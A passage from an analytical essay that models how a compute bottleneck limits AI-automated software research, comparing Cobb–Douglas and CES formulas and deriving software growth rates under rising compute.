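The bottleneck barely affects the first doubling, but it raises the time for ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, from under four years to decades or centuries. A year of unexpectedly fast progress after parity would therefore be little evidence about whether the bottleneck exists. Forethought's r of 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed compute, so the table isn't a correction to its results.

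Cobb–Douglas may overstate the effect of AI labour, because it puts no upper limit on research speed. The more general CES formula sets effort equal to (αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ). It gives nearly the same results as Cobb–Douglas when ρ is close to zero. When ρ is negative, compute limits effort however much labour is added. These illustrative figures use equal weights and hold compute constant.

| Increase in labour | Effort, Cobb–Douglas | Effort, ρ = −0.15 | Effort, ρ = −2 |
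|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 6.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 900-fold | 30-fold | 13-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Unlimited | unlimited | about 100-fold | 1.4-fold |

METR describes the AI Futures Model as using a median ρ of −0.15, with a range that includes zero. Kwa chose Cobb–Douglas for his simpler model and argued that the choice makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he simulates. The table supports this if ρ is near −0.15, since the two formulas then differ by a tenth for a 10-fold change and a third for a 100-fold change. If ρ is closer to −2, the choice matters much more, because extra labour adds almost nothing after the first tenfold increase.

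Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute replace each other from how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that it is unsettled whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest a weaker compute bottleneck. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight on compute of about 0.22, since 10^(−0.22) is 0.6. If labour has the remaining 0.78, progress accelerates when r is above 1.28. But the researchers were imagining a modest change to their present jobs, and their answers may not hold when there are hundreds of times as many researchers per chip.

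Another reply is that AI researchers would adapt. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, though his model leaves out this shift. Better research taste also weakens the bottleneck, because researchers can make more discoveries with the same chips. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on abilities that no one has yet measured well.

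The objection is also strongest when compute is fixed, and companies may still be adding chips when AI reaches parity. In METR's simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. AI never automates all of the research, and labour has a weight of only 12% to 35%. Software growth is slower than exponential, but most simulations still give at least a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency by 2035.

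We can see why by letting compute grow at a constant rate g_C in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If αr is below 1, software settles into growth at the rate

g_A = (1 − α)g_C/(1/r − α).

With r = 1.2, α = 1/3 and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, software improves about 3.6-fold a year and doubles every 6.5 months. If labour stayed constant instead of rising with software, software would improve 2.1-fold a year. The calculation leaves out the extra AI researchers that new chips could run, so it probably understates the effect of automation.

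R/I doesn't appear in this growth rate. The initial research stock affects how quickly software approaches the steady pace, but after enough years of growing compute, the date we started counting research no longer matters.
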